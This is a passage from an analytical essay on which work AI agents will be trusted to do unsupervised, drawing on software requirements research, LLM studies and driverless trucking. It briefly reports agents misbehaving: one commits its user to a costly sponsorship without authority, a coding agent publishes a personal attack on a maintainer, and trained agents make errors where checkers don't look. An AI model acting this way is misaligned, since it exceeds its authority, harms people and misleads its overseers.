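Catalini and colleagues say the model explains why people first adopted AI widely for chat, images and short pieces of code, which they can check in seconds. That pattern counts against a simple version of the precise-goals view, since people often ask for a picture in very vague terms and keep the one they like. But it is evidence about where people use AI rather than where AI can work autonomously, because in most of these cases a person looked at the result before doing anything with it.

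The model also complicates the checking view. Companies have an incentive to use agents in the Runaway Risk Zone, because the output is nearly free and other people bear much of the risk. If they do, ease of checking will predict where agents do good work better than it predicts where companies let them work unsupervised. Having a second AI check the first may not solve this, because Catalini and colleagues expect similar systems to miss the same errors.

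### Work that is easier to do than to check

The checking view is most useful if judging work is usually easier than doing it. Leike defends this assumption in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* with the example of a smartphone, which is much easier to choose than to build. He accepts some exceptions, particularly in cryptography, where encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption.

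Mathematics also has tasks that are easier to do than to check. It is easy to write a program that stops, such as one that prints the number 5 and ends, but no method can determine for every possible program whether it will ever stop. Similarly, anyone can produce a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two primes, such as 101 × 103 = 10,403. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, someone who receives only the product will struggle to check that it has exactly two prime factors.

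A principal doesn't have to be able to check every possible piece of work, as long as agents can deliver the work in a form the principal can check. In the prime-number example, the agent can supply the two factors along with the product, which makes the check quick. Similarly, if it isn't obvious that a program will stop, the principal can reject it and ask for a simpler one.

Checking helps less when the principal needs to know that something is absent. If an agent reports a security flaw, an engineer can usually confirm it by attacking the program. If the agent reports that the program is secure, the engineer has to consider everything an attacker might try. Finding a flaw may therefore be ready for delegation long before making sure there are none. The problem is worse if training has taught the agent to produce work that merely looks right, because its mistakes will tend to be where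 checkers don't look.

Work can be hard to check for other reasons, and these won't all delay agents equally. A large training run is hard to check because it is expensive, but developers may pay for the check if the work is valuable enough. Wei gives the example of a new diet, which takes seconds to invent but years to test on a general population. Money can't remove most of that delay, although early signs or simulations may shorten it.

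Whether a prison sentence is fair is even harder to check, because people disagree about the standard. Someone first has to decide whose judgement counts, which is partly a matter of specifying the goal. Some other work seems impossible to check only because current attempts are too bad to be worth grading. Once attempts are partly right, a checker can start to tell better ones from worse.

Dividing a large job can make it easier to check. *DelegateEval* (2026) describes a method from Tomašev and colleagues called "contract-first decomposition", which splits a job repeatedly until a test, a proof or some other method can confirm that each part is complete. An agent writing a marketing plan could show that the budget adds up, that the venues are available and that every factual claim has a source, but the plan might still not sell anything. Because someone must decide in advance how the agent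 will show that each part is done, the method also makes the goal more precise.

### Clear goals and expensive mistakes

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI spreads slowly where its mistakes have serious consequences. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour or outcomes, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most of these used simple statistical techniques that were decades old. They attribute much of the delay in adopting newer techniques to safety, because developers struggle to anticipate every condition that a complex model will meet.

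One example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made by the medical software company Epic. The goal was clear, and doctors could later see which patients developed the condition. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so the tool was using information that wouldn't be available when a hospital needed the prediction.

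The sepsis tool shows that a clear goal and a measurable outcome don't guarantee a trustworthy test. It is weaker evidence that danger delays adoption, because hospitals adopted it. They could adopt it partly because it sent alerts to doctors and left treatment decisions to them.

Harmful mistakes also slow down learning. Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and other games in hours by playing against itself. Losing a practice game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle, in which better technology let them drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, which developers used to improve the technology again. This process took more than two decades because safety limited how much developers could expand each round.

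The cost of mistakes is partly a problem of checking, because it can take a long time to prove that a system is safe enough. In the invented trucking example used earlier to illustrate delegation, the truck had to have fewer than one disaster in about 33,000 trips. A crash is easy to recognise, but the company would need roughly 100,000 trips without a disaster to be 95% confident that the truck met this limit. A truck with a disaster rate exactly at the limit would still have about a 5% chance of completing that many trips without one.

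Dangerous domains aren't always the last to be automated. Waymo provides more than a million driverless rides a month, even though driving mistakes can kill people. Financial trading was also automated despite the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated high-frequency trading probably played a part, and approve of the curbs on trading that followed. But firms had given fast, automated systems control over large sums of money before those curbs existed.

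In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the technology, so improving its design won't remove them. They point out that American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. They also say that a new AI breakthrough shouldn't make people more sceptical of their view, so progress on benchmarks can't settle the matter. The dates when dangerous and harmless work become autonomous can help to test their view.

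A critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical domains and that organisations limit its pace, but objects that the essay it answers uses these points to understate AI's overall impact. The disagreement is therefore more about how much AI will change the world than about whether AI tends to reach dangerous work later.

### Who pays when an agent goes wrong

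The cost of mistakes delays autonomy only if the people choosing whether to use an agent expect to bear it. Suppose an agent saves a company $10 per task but does $50,000 of damage to someone else once in every thousand tasks. The expected damage is $50 per task, so a company that had to pay for all of it wouldn't use the agent. A company that had to pay for only a tenth would expect to pay $5 per task, less than the $10 it saves, and would use it. Criminals may face even less restraint. Kapoor and Narayanan noted in May 2026 that an attacker can use AI to do harm without waiting for an organisation to adopt it.

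According to *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), liability for harm caused by an AI under American law depends on how much the user controlled its output and how far its developer could foresee its uses and harms. If a contract drafted with ChatGPT contains errors, courts will probably hold the user liable. For a fully autonomous system, the focus moves to the manufacturer. A company that turns a drafting assistant into an unsupervised agent may therefore take on liability that its customers used to bear, even if the goal stays the same. This gives the company a reason to keep asking for human approval even after the agent needs little help.

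Recent laws make it harder for companies to avoid this responsibility. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, treats software and AI systems as products. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that producers are liable for defects even if the victim can't prove negligence, including defects that arise from what a system learns after its release. Yao (2026) notes in *Acting with AI* that a California law, AB 316, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from using its autonomy alone as a defence.

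Clear goals still matter under these laws. Yao describes a man who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, or about $31,000. He told the organisers he couldn't pay, and they threatened to bar him from the event. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

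Under the traditional law of agency, principals are responsible for what their agents do within the authority the agents have or appear to have. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reviews work by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, who argues that the limits of this authority can be unclear when the agent is an AI. An instruction to "spend nothing without asking me" would have set a clear limit for the Davos agent and made it easier to show afterwards that the agent had exceeded its authority, although the organisers might still have had a claim. The risk of liability can therefore give principals a reason to state their goals more precisely.

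Yao proposes that developers should also build agents that check the limits on a task and keep a detailed log. Courts could then use the log to find where an agent departed from what the user authorised.

Liability won't always delay autonomy. Catalini and colleagues expect some companies to sell guaranteed outcomes and take on the risk of failure. A customer who doesn't trust an agent might still use it if the supplier promised to pay for any damage. Strict liability could therefore make suppliers more cautious and customers less so, and we can't tell from the legal arguments alone which effect will be larger.

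Some people will also use agents despite the legal risk. Yao describes a case from February 2026 in which an autonomous coding agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution. The agent's operator had reportedly given it minimal instructions and broad freedom, and hadn't reviewed the post.

### Where the predictions differ

The table compares the three views on jobs that are equally difficult for machines but differ in clarity, ease of checking and risk. "Early" and "late" are relative to the other jobs.

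| Type of work | Example | Precise goals matter most | Checking matters most | Cost of mistakes matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear but hard to check | Find every surviving letter by a minor poet | Early | Late | Early |
| Unclear but easy to judge on sight | Design a logo that "feels like us" | Late | Early | Early |
| Clear but dangerous | Fell a tree beside a house so that it lands on the lawn | Early | Early | Late |
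| Unclear but harmless | Recommend a novel that will broaden my outlook | Late | Late | Early |

Comparing the letters with the logo is the best way to test whether precise goals or easy checking matters more. Mistakes do little harm in either task, so risk gives little reason to expect agents to succeed at one before the other. Anyone can confirm that a letter on the agent's list is genuine, but confirming that the list is complete means repeating the search. The client can reject a bad logo in seconds.

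Choosing a novel to broaden a reader's outlook separates the cost of mistakes from the other two explanations. The reader can't define a broader outlook and may not know whether the book has helped even after finishing it. If people routinely let agents choose novels but still supervise them when they fell trees, the most likely reason is that a bad novel does little harm.

The tree is a less certain case for the checking view. Anyone can see where it has landed, but nobody can stand it up again for another attempt. Felling it therefore fails Karpathy's requirement that a system can start again, unless developers can train the agent in a good simulation. A forecaster who values checks mainly because they let AI practise would move the tree towards "late". The logo could move that way too, because one client's verdict is enough to accept a design but gives far too little feedback to train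 an AI to make them.

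## Can principals state their goals in advance? Evidence from software requirements

When we sort jobs into clear and unclear ones, we treat clarity as a fixed property of the work. That makes sense only if principals can state their goals in advance when they try. Software is a good place to check this, because clients have paid people to write down what they want for more than half a century, and researchers have studied what goes wrong.

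### How clients find out what they want

Software engineers call this work *requirements elicitation*. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a research survey, describes it as identifying a system's stakeholders, investigating their work and needs, and deciding what the system should cover.

Suppose a dental practice wants new booking software. An analyst lists everyone the software will affect, including the owner, the dentists, the receptionists and the patients. She interviews some of them and watches the front desk for a few days. Then she looks for contradictions in what they told her, gets someone to settle them, and writes down requirements such as "a receptionist can move an appointment in under 30 seconds". People at the practice read the requirements or try a mock-up, and confirm that the requirements describe what they want. From then on, anyone who wants a change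 has to request it, and someone decides whether it is worth the cost.

This can go wrong even if everyone is competent and honest. The receptionists always leave a gap after one talkative patient, but they don't mention it because they no longer notice doing it. This is Polanyi's paradox applied to a goal. The owner wants every slot filled, while the dentists want two slots a day kept free for emergencies. Halfway through the project, the practice buys a second surgery across town, so by June a requirement from March is no longer right. Then the dentists see the first version, which has a column for each dentist, and realise that they organise their day by treatment room.

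Better interviewing might have uncovered the receptionists' habit, but it couldn't have settled the argument about emergencies, because someone had to make a decision. The dentists probably also had to see the wrong calendar before they could describe what they wanted.

### What surveys of software projects can show

The best-known international survey of these problems is NaPiRE, short for "Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering". Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering*, analysed answers from 228 companies in ten countries, collected in 2014 and 2015. One person answered for each company or business unit and picked the five most critical problems from a list of 21. These were the five that people chose most often:

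| Problem | Companies naming it | Share of those that blamed it for project failure |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or hidden requirements | 48% | 39% |
| Poor communication with the customer | 41% | 48% |
| Moving targets (changing goals, processes or requirements) | 33% | 51% |
| Requirements too abstract, with several possible readings | 33% | 37% |
| Not enough time | 32% | 33% |

When respondents explained why targets moved, their most common reasons were changing business needs and customers who didn't know what they wanted.

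The survey shows that people in the industry worry about unclear goals, but it doesn't measure how much damage unclear goals do. All 21 options were problems with requirements, so respondents couldn't choose another cause, such as bad code. The researchers also recruited companies by invitation, and a third of the answers came from Brazil. *Req-Space* (2026) relies on the survey but notes that such findings don't measure whether reviewing requirements works.

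The 1994 CHAOS report by the Standish Group, an American research firm, contains more famous but less useful figures. It put the average cost overrun of software projects at 189%. Jorgensen and Molokken-Ostvold (2006), in *How large are software cost overruns?*, noted that researchers, consultants and government advisers often repeat this number. A column in Communications of the ACM traced most claims of a "software crisis" to the same report. People also cite the report as evidence about requirements, because it attributed many failures to causes such as a lack of user involvement.

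The Standish Group's *The CHAOS Manifesto* (2011) counts a project as successful if it arrives on time and on budget with the required features. By that standard, 37% of projects succeeded in 2010. But the result depends on the forecast. A system that costs $1 million is within budget if its managers predicted $1.2 million and over budget if they predicted $800,000. *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (2010) applies Standish's definitions to 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 real projects and concludes that the resulting figures didn't reflect what happened in those projects. It also argues that averaging forecasts with unknown biases makes the figures meaningless.

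Another flaw in the definition is that it assumes the client knew what it wanted at the start. If "required features" means the features on the original list, a project counts as less successful when the client learns something and sensibly changes the list.

### The FBI's 800 pages

In 2001, FBI agents still recorded investigations on paper forms and in an outdated database that many of them avoided. The bureau hired a contractor, Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), to put a web interface on the database and four other programs. After the attacks of 11 September, the FBI decided this wasn't enough and asked SAIC for an entirely new system, the Virtual Case File, which would let agents search for connections between cases.

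Goldstein (2005) interviewed people on both sides for the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* and described how they worked out the requirements. For six months in 2002, agents and engineers met in two-week sessions and drew the FBI's existing and future procedures on whiteboards. After each session, the agents spent two weeks checking SAIC's notes and flow charts and preparing for the next. This produced a document of more than 800 pages, and the two sides agreed on a baseline set of requirements in November 2002.

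Much of the detail was about how the system should look. Matthew Patton, a security engineer who spent three months at SAIC, recalled requirements for particular buttons, colours and logos. He said people were designing the layout "before they had actually even figured out what they wanted the system to do". Patton was speaking from memory and had left after a dispute, but Sherry Higgins, the FBI manager who had reported him to the bureau's security division, made a similar criticism. She told Goldstein that the agents dictated how SAIC should build things when they should have explained what they needed.

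Once the FBI agents saw working screens, they started asking for changes, roughly 400 in a year. Rick Reynolds, an SAIC vice president, summed up their reaction as "That isn't what I meant." When SAIC had finished about a quarter of the system, the FBI asked for a navigation trail on every screen, so eight teams had to change what they had built.

SAIC delivered the software in December 2003, and the FBI rejected it. An arbitrator examined 59 disputed issues and attributed 19 to changes in the FBI's requirements and 40 to SAIC's errors. Further tests turned up 400 more deficiencies. The FBI abandoned the system in spring 2005 after spending $170 million, including $105 million on code it couldn't use.

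The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Management of the Trilogy Information Technology Modernization Project* (2005) lists eight causes of the wider programme's delays and rising costs, beginning with poorly defined and evolving requirements. One project manager estimated that the programme's scope had grown by about 80%. The other causes included unrealistic schedules, weak contracts and the turnover of 15 senior IT managers in just over three years.

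So the FBI was often precise about the wrong things. Its document specified buttons, but its contract with SAIC had no formal criteria for accepting or rejecting the finished software. According to another project manager, the original choice of which five programs to replace was based on an assumption by IT managers, not an objective study of the bureau's needs.

Better goals alone probably wouldn't have saved the project, though. The arbitrator blamed SAIC for two thirds of the disputed issues, and engineers who reviewed the design found 37 basic flaws. One server's backup sat directly below it, so a spilled can of soda could have disabled both. In terms of the delegation condition, there was a high chance both of pursuing the wrong result and of failing to deliver the right one.

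The next stage of the project fits the precise-goals view less well. SAIC built a small pilot that let FBI agents fill in forms and send them to their supervisors electronically. This time SAIC and the FBI fixed the requirements, the acceptance criteria and a strict schedule in advance, and SAIC delivered on time. But the pilot didn't make most users more productive, because the FBI's record-keeping rules still required them to print each form, get it signed and file it. The pilot's manager said that productivity had never been its goal, and that the FBI had learned from it that electronic forms and electronic record-keeping had to be introduced together.

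The FBI spent $170 million on the Virtual Case File. The inspector general doubted that a future system would gain much technically from it, but thought the effort had helped the bureau define its requirements.

### Why building changes the specification

Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, explained this problem in *No Silver Bullet* (1987), long before the FBI ran into it. He argued that the hardest part of making software was "deciding precisely what to build". He thought clients usually couldn't specify a modern system completely and correctly until they had tried some versions of it, so better programming tools would not remove the main difficulty.

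William Swartout and Robert Balzer argued in *On the Inevitable Intertwining of Specification and Implementation* (1982) that engineers couldn't finish specifying what a system should do before deciding how it would do it, as they were supposed to. Their reasons were that nobody foresees everything and that physical limits force changes to the goal. One of their examples was a machine that slides packages down pipes and flips switches to send each one to its bin. The obvious specification is that every package must reach the right bin. But packages sometimes bunch together, leaving no time to flip a switch between them, so some must go astray. Only someone thinking about how the machine works will discover this, and the client then has to decide what should happen to those packages, which the original goal didn't cover.

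In practice, developers responded by building software iteratively. A team builds a small working part, shows it to the client, revises the plan and repeats, often every few weeks. "Agile" methods such as Scrum made this routine. They suit clients like the dentists, who need to see the wrong calendar before they can say what they want, and they let a client change its mind without rewriting an 800-page document.

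The NaPiRE answers only partly fit this explanation. Moving targets were among the top five problems for companies of every size that planned their projects in advance, and for large agile companies, but not for small or medium agile ones. Incomplete or hidden requirements were in the top three for every group. Among large companies, 44% of the agile ones and 47% of the others named them. Showing people a version helps only if they come to see it, and one respondent complained that the customer "is busy and skips meetings".

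Iteration also doesn't help much if the contract is written as if the goal were already settled. SAIC was building the Virtual Case File iteratively and showing each piece to FBI agents. But it had set its price expecting only minor changes after the baseline, and the agents sometimes had just two days to review a batch of code.

### What it costs to find out late

A principal can practically work out its goal along the way only if late changes are inexpensive. According to a popular rule, they are very expensive. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) quotes the usual version, from the software engineers Barry Boehm and Victor Basili: fixing a problem after delivery often costs about 100 times as much as fixing it during requirements and design, or about five times as much in small, non-critical systems.

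*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced nearly every citation of this rule to a 1981 book by Boehm and related work, which drew on large systems from the 1970s. The researchers then tested the rule on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. The median requirements error took 13 minutes to fix if the team caught it in a requirements review and 24 minutes if it survived until system testing. The slowest tenth of these errors took at least 42 and 126 minutes, respectively. The researchers couldn't distinguish these increases from chance, and they found nothing like a hundredfold rise.

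Their result casts doubt on the rule as a general law, but it doesn't show that late discoveries are harmless. Half the projects had six people or fewer and lasted about two months or less. All of them used a method that emphasises early reviews, and the data stopped before delivery. The teams also logged every correction as a defect, including typing errors. An organisation that discovers it has commissioned the wrong system would need much longer than 24 minutes to fix the problem.

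Coding agents can make rebuilding software much cheaper. If a wrong version costs $50 and takes an afternoon, a principal can find out what it wants by rejecting versions, and precise instructions at the start are less useful. Discovering a requirement late is still expensive when the agent's work has already affected customers, contracts or physical equipment.

### What language models guess

Language models also change the problem by filling in requirements that nobody stated. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how well models do this. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of a task's requirements, and automated checks tested the output against all 20.

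In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was highest for formatting requirements (70.7%) and lowest for requirements that apply only in certain situations (22.9%), such as warning travellers about the weather.

The guesses were also unstable. Switching to another version of the same model cut accuracy by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to write text that readers could skim. Results for unstated requirements also varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another. A principal who likes something an agent does, but never specified it, may therefore lose it in an update without being told.

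Stating every requirement in the prompt worked poorly. The models followed a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for a smaller model, Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted with each other, but the models also failed to follow many that didn't. Yang and colleagues got better results by searching for a subset of requirements to include, which raised Llama's average accuracy by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%.

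These models are now old, and newer ones probably guess missing requirements better and handle longer instructions. It is less clear that better models will solve the problem of finding out which requirements are missing. Suppose a requirement applies to one in five requests, and the model violates it in half of those cases. Each output then has a 10% chance of containing a violation. A developer who spots every violation would have to read 29 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing one (1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95), and might have to repeat this after each update.

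### Agents that ask first

An agent can also elicit some of the requirements itself. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from real software jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent got an incomplete request and could ask a simulated client an unlimited number of questions. Then it had to build the software without further help. The researchers also tested two of the weaker models without letting the agent ask questions and, separately, with the complete requirements provided at the start. The table shows how often the software passed every test.

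| What the agent had | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete request, no questions | 6% | 5% |
| Incomplete request, then questions | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

This strongly supports one part of the precise-goals view, because the same agents went from almost always failing to usually succeeding once they had the full requirements. The gap probably exaggerates how bad the software written without them was, since the tests required exact input and output formats that an agent could hardly guess. Asking questions closed more than half of the gap. The best model in the wider comparison, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% of the tasks after asking questions.

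But the simulated client was much better informed than the FBI. It had the complete requirements, and they never changed. Where the real client had changed its mind, the researchers used its final decision, and they excluded design work that was hard to judge objectively. The study therefore tested how well agents can extract a goal that already exists, not whether they can help a client who hasn't formed one yet. In the real conversations behind the tasks, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came out in the first quarter of the recorded exchange. The rest came later, when a freelancer might already have started building.

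Other researchers are working on the same step. *Eliciting Specifications* (2026) describes an agent that asks up to three or ten questions and then writes a fuller description, which another model turns into a formal specification. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* covers tools that interview a user or combine several people's expectations, but notes that evaluations of these tools haven't established how the resulting requirements compare in coverage or agreement. An agent can ask the dentists and the owner about emergency slots, but if they disagree, somebody still has to decide.

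### Clarity as a product of earlier work

Someone opening an online shop today can ask for "a basket, a checkout and refunds within 30 days" and expect a competent developer to understand, because thousands of earlier shops tried versions that annoyed customers and then fixed the problems. In 1994, the same request would have left the developer far more to guess. Similarly, the part of the Virtual Case File that SAIC salvaged for the pilot was the routing of forms for approval, which the FBI had done on paper since the 1920s.

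If clear goals often come from experience, they are a doubtful explanation for where agents succeed first. Mature fields tend to have clear goals, but they also have standard tests, experienced suppliers and a long record of what goes wrong. Agents might do well there for any of these reasons. A fair test would therefore have to compare equally mature fields, and it may be hard to find any whose goals differ much in clarity.

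A ranking of jobs by how clear their goals are can also go out of date. If agents make trial versions easier to produce, principals in fields with vague goals will see more of them and may reach a usable specification in weeks instead of years. Working with supervised agents would then help principals define their goals clearly enough for agents to work unsupervised.

A narrower version of the precise-goals view is still consistent with this. Once a principal leaves an agent alone, the agent still needs the missing facts, as the Upwork tasks suggest. But the view should then predict success less by field and more by how often a kind of job has been repeated. In almost any field, including marketing, we should expect principals to let an agent work unsupervised on the tenth job of a kind well before they would on the first.

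## Restricting the setting instead of the goal

A principal who can't state everything they want can still limit where the agent works. Developers of self-driving vehicles have taken this approach furthest by defining an operational design domain (ODD) for each system.

The term comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) repeats the standard's definition of an ODD as the conditions under which a driving system is "specifically designed to function". It lists limits on geography, surroundings, time of day and traffic as possible conditions. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that operates only within a fixed area, in daylight, at up to 25 mph.

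### What an ODD contains

Engineers who write an ODD can follow the international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), which sorts the conditions into three groups. The table applies these groups to the route between Dallas and Houston where Aurora first ran trucks without drivers, using details mostly from Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025).

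| Group | What it covers | Dallas to Houston at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Things that stay in one place, such as roads, junctions, signs and bridges | Roads between terminals in south Dallas and north Houston, with speed limits of 25 to 75 mph, including highway work zones |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, dust, light and data connections | Daylight, no bad weather, steady wind up to 25 mph and gusts up to 35 mph |
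| Dynamic elements | Other road users and the vehicle itself | Dense traffic, and a truck that travels at up to 75 mph |

ISO asks for objective limits. If a system can handle only light rain, its ODD needs a figure, such as less than 2.5 millimetres an hour. One limit can depend on another, so a vehicle might be allowed 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. Broad terms are risky because a developer who lists "rainfall" without a figure has included cloudbursts, and one who lists a zone has included everything in it that the document doesn't exclude.

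### From the document to a safe stop

Aurora starts with the roads it wants to serve. Its staff drive them by hand to collect data, and its engineers simulate the situations they expect on those roads. They also work out what could go wrong and turn each hazard into a requirement they can test.

ISO also calls for tests at the boundary of the permitted conditions and outside it, where the system should, for example, refuse to switch on. Driving on public roads can't supply all of these tests, because the most dangerous situations are rare. Aurora had never observed a person lying in the road, so it collected examples on a closed track.

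Aurora also simulated fatal heavy-truck crashes that happened on the Dallas to Houston route between 2018 and 2022. It concluded that its system would have prevented all 29 crashes set off by a vehicle the system could have been driving. Aurora built and judged these simulations itself, so they are weaker evidence than a long record of real trips.

Software can keep a truck off the wrong kind of road by never planning a route along it. Weather is harder, because it can change after the truck has left. Suppose that an Aurora truck sets out under a clear sky and meets thick dust:

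1. The truck compares what its sensors detect with the limits in its ODD. ISO wants this monitoring to give enough warning to act before the vehicle crosses a limit.
2. If dust has coated a sensor, nozzles clean it with compressed air and washer fluid.
3. If the truck still can't see well enough for normal driving, it slows down.
4. If conditions are outside the ODD, the truck finds somewhere to stop. Aurora has chosen places in advance on the roads beside the highway, because stopping on the shoulder of a busy freeway is dangerous too.
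5. A specialist at a remote command centre reviews the situation and can clear the truck to continue.

Engineers call the stopped state a "minimal risk condition".

According to guidance from the University of York, developers who can't show that a vehicle is safe in its defined conditions may need to restrict those conditions further. Aurora, for example, doesn't send its trucks out on icy roads because it hasn't designed its system for them. This restriction makes a trip less likely to fail, but it doesn't clarify the goal.

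Someone still has to decide when the evidence is good enough. At Aurora, a board of the company's own senior leaders decides. A critic quoted by Government Technology before the launch asked whether companies that might profit from the technology should decide that it is safe.

### Adding night, rain and new roads

Widening an ODD requires much more testing because each new condition has to be tested in combination with the others. Aurora lists 11 basic skills its system needs, such as merging, handling work zones and avoiding debris. Suppose its engineers have to test every skill on three types of road, then add night, two strengths of rain and finally city streets. Apart from the 11 skills, the numbers are invented.

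| Permitted conditions | Skills × roads × light × weather | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Dry daylight | 11 × 3 × 1 × 1 | 33 |
| Night added | 11 × 3 × 2 × 1 | 66 |
| Light and medium rain added | 11 × 3 × 2 × 3 | 198 |
| City streets added | 11 × 4 × 2 × 3 | 264 |

Each combination also needs many variations in speed, distance and the behaviour of other drivers. If each has 1,000 variations, the three additions raise the total from 33,000 tests to 264,000. Aurora ran more than four million tests before it released new software in February 2026 (Aurora, 2026).

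Aurora widened its ODD in small steps. On 1 May 2025, it announced regular driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston (Aurora, 2025). By the end of July, it had added night driving on the same route (Aurora, 2025). In October the trucks began running from Fort Worth to El Paso, but only westwards. According to Aurora's *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025), the company was still validating the return trip, and it had needed to test how the trucks behaved in dust storms before opening the route. The February software added the return trip, the extension to Phoenix, and driving in rain, fog and heavy wind.

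An order to take a trailer from El Paso to Fort Worth is as precise as an order for the return trip, and it is no less precise at midnight or in the rain. Yet bad weather restricted Aurora's driverless operations in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025. Paxton notes that highway trucking "seems well defined", since it is mostly driving along a known route, but that for years it kept looking ready without making much progress. The goal was clear throughout, but Aurora had to gather evidence about the conditions one step at a time.

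Later steps went faster. Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports that the company validated driverless trips between Dallas and Laredo within six weeks of its first supervised runs there. Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) had attributed the company's optimism to the "self-similarity" of American interstates. If interstates are that similar, the skills carry over and a new lane mainly needs a new map. The multiplication in the table would then overstate the work of expanding after the first few lanes.

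But some of the work has to be repeated when the vehicle changes. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Aurora put its new trucks on the Dallas to Houston lane first, although it already had ten driverless routes. In May, Aurora was still supervising its trucks on the route to Oklahoma City and working on handling heavier rain and more complicated roadworks.

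Company announcements can be misleading about when these steps happened. Aurora's press release of 11 February 2026 included Dallas to Laredo in its driverless network, but its shareholder letter of the same day described those trips as supervised. An observer also rode in the driverless trucks, at a partner company's request, until the new trucks arrived.

### What counts as good driving

An ODD specifies where and when the vehicle drives, but leaves "drive safely and considerately" largely undefined. ISO deliberately limits the ODD to operating conditions, so any description of the behaviour developers want belongs in the test scenarios.

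Aurora writes some of that behaviour as fixed rules, such as stopping at red lights. The system learns the rest by observing the company's expert drivers. Engineers might compare when the software would begin a right turn with when the experts began theirs. For much of a trip, considerate driving in practice therefore means roughly what a trained Aurora driver would do. The system can learn from examples how much room to leave for a nervous motorist who wants to merge, which is the sort of judgement Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought designers would struggle to reward.

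This counts against a strict version of the precise-goals view, because customers have accepted an agent whose standard of conduct is mostly unwritten. Demonstrations could reasonably count as another way of specifying a goal, but then the view would no longer require that principals can state what they want. It would also be harder to judge in advance which goals are clear, since people can provide demonstrations of almost any work they do well.

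### Conditions that nobody listed

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long warned that developers can't list everything a vehicle will meet. In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (2019), he and Frank Fratrik listed factors that a plan for validating a vehicle should consider, from road friction, glare and electromagnetic interference to local customs for how drivers negotiate with one another. They offered the list as a starting point, not a complete one.

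Koopman's *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) explains why finding and fixing problems one by one may not be enough. In an invented example, two trucks on different lanes each meet something their developers didn't foresee once every 1,000 miles. The first lane has only ten kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 10,000 miles, so after 100,000 miles the developers have almost certainly seen and fixed all ten. The second lane has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 million miles. After the same distance, the developers have fixed about 100 kinds and reduced the rate of surprises by 0.1%.

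Developers largely accept that the list can't be complete. ISO's standard states that no practical ODD covers every occurrence in the real world, so it calls for a fallback when the vehicle leaves its ODD. Aurora tries to discover unknown dangers through brainstorming, simulation and road tests, then fixes them or keeps its trucks away from them. It also argues that a vehicle can handle things that nobody listed. Its engineers haven't trained the system to recognise aircraft, but they expect it to track a helicopter that lands on the highway and steer around it, as it would with any other large object.

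The reply works best for surprises that the sensors detect as problems, such as dust or a large obstacle. It works less well when the vehicle doesn't detect the problem, or when stopping does harm, as it did when Waymo's stationary cars blocked junctions during the San Francisco power cut.

Even familiar conditions can cause problems. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars had driven into work zones. Popa (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that the regulator called this "an imminent hazard to public safety" and that Waymo paused freeway rides in every market. Roadworks are foreseeable, but an entry such as "work zones" covers an enormous variety of cones, barriers, diversions and workers. The remedy was to restrict where the cars could drive rather than to change the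 passengers' goals.

### Metros, mines and ports

Agents were driving in closed settings long before this. The table gives early examples of regular driverless operation. The later counts come from the public transport association UITP for metros, the research firm GlobalData for mines and the International Transport Forum for ports.

| Setting | Early examples | Later scale |
|---|---|---|
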